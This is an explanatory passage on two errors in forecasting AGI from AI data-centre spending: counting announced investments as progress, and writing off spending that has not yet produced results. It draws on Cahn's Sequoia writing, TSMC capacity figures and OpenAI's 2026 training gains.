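Premature credit means treating announced spending as progress. A forecaster who predicted an earlier date for AGI because a company announced a $50 billion site would be counting results from chips not yet installed, running workloads not yet chosen. Money also can't speed up every step. An article by Cahn for Sequoia Capital cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that the chipmaker TSMC had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. When chip factories are already at capacity, a larger budget may mostly raise the price of chips.

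Premature dismissal means writing off spending because it has produced nothing yet. In 2025 Cahn wrote that model progress had tapered off "despite much larger training clusters", and at the end of the year predicted in *AI in 2026* that 2026 would bring delays for both data centres and AGI. Some data centres were late, including parts of Stargate. But AI improved faster in 2026 than before, and one explanation for the sudden drop in OpenAI's pre-training loss is that the company finally used chips it had already bought. If so, the spending that looked wasted in 2025 produced results later.

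Progress that follows spending doesn't prove that the spending caused it, since methods also improved during the same months. But a forecaster can avoid the worst errors by comparing each year's models with the chips that were running when developers built them, rather than with that year's spending announcements. On that basis, the money companies promised in 2026 can't count as evidence for or against AGI until about 2028.
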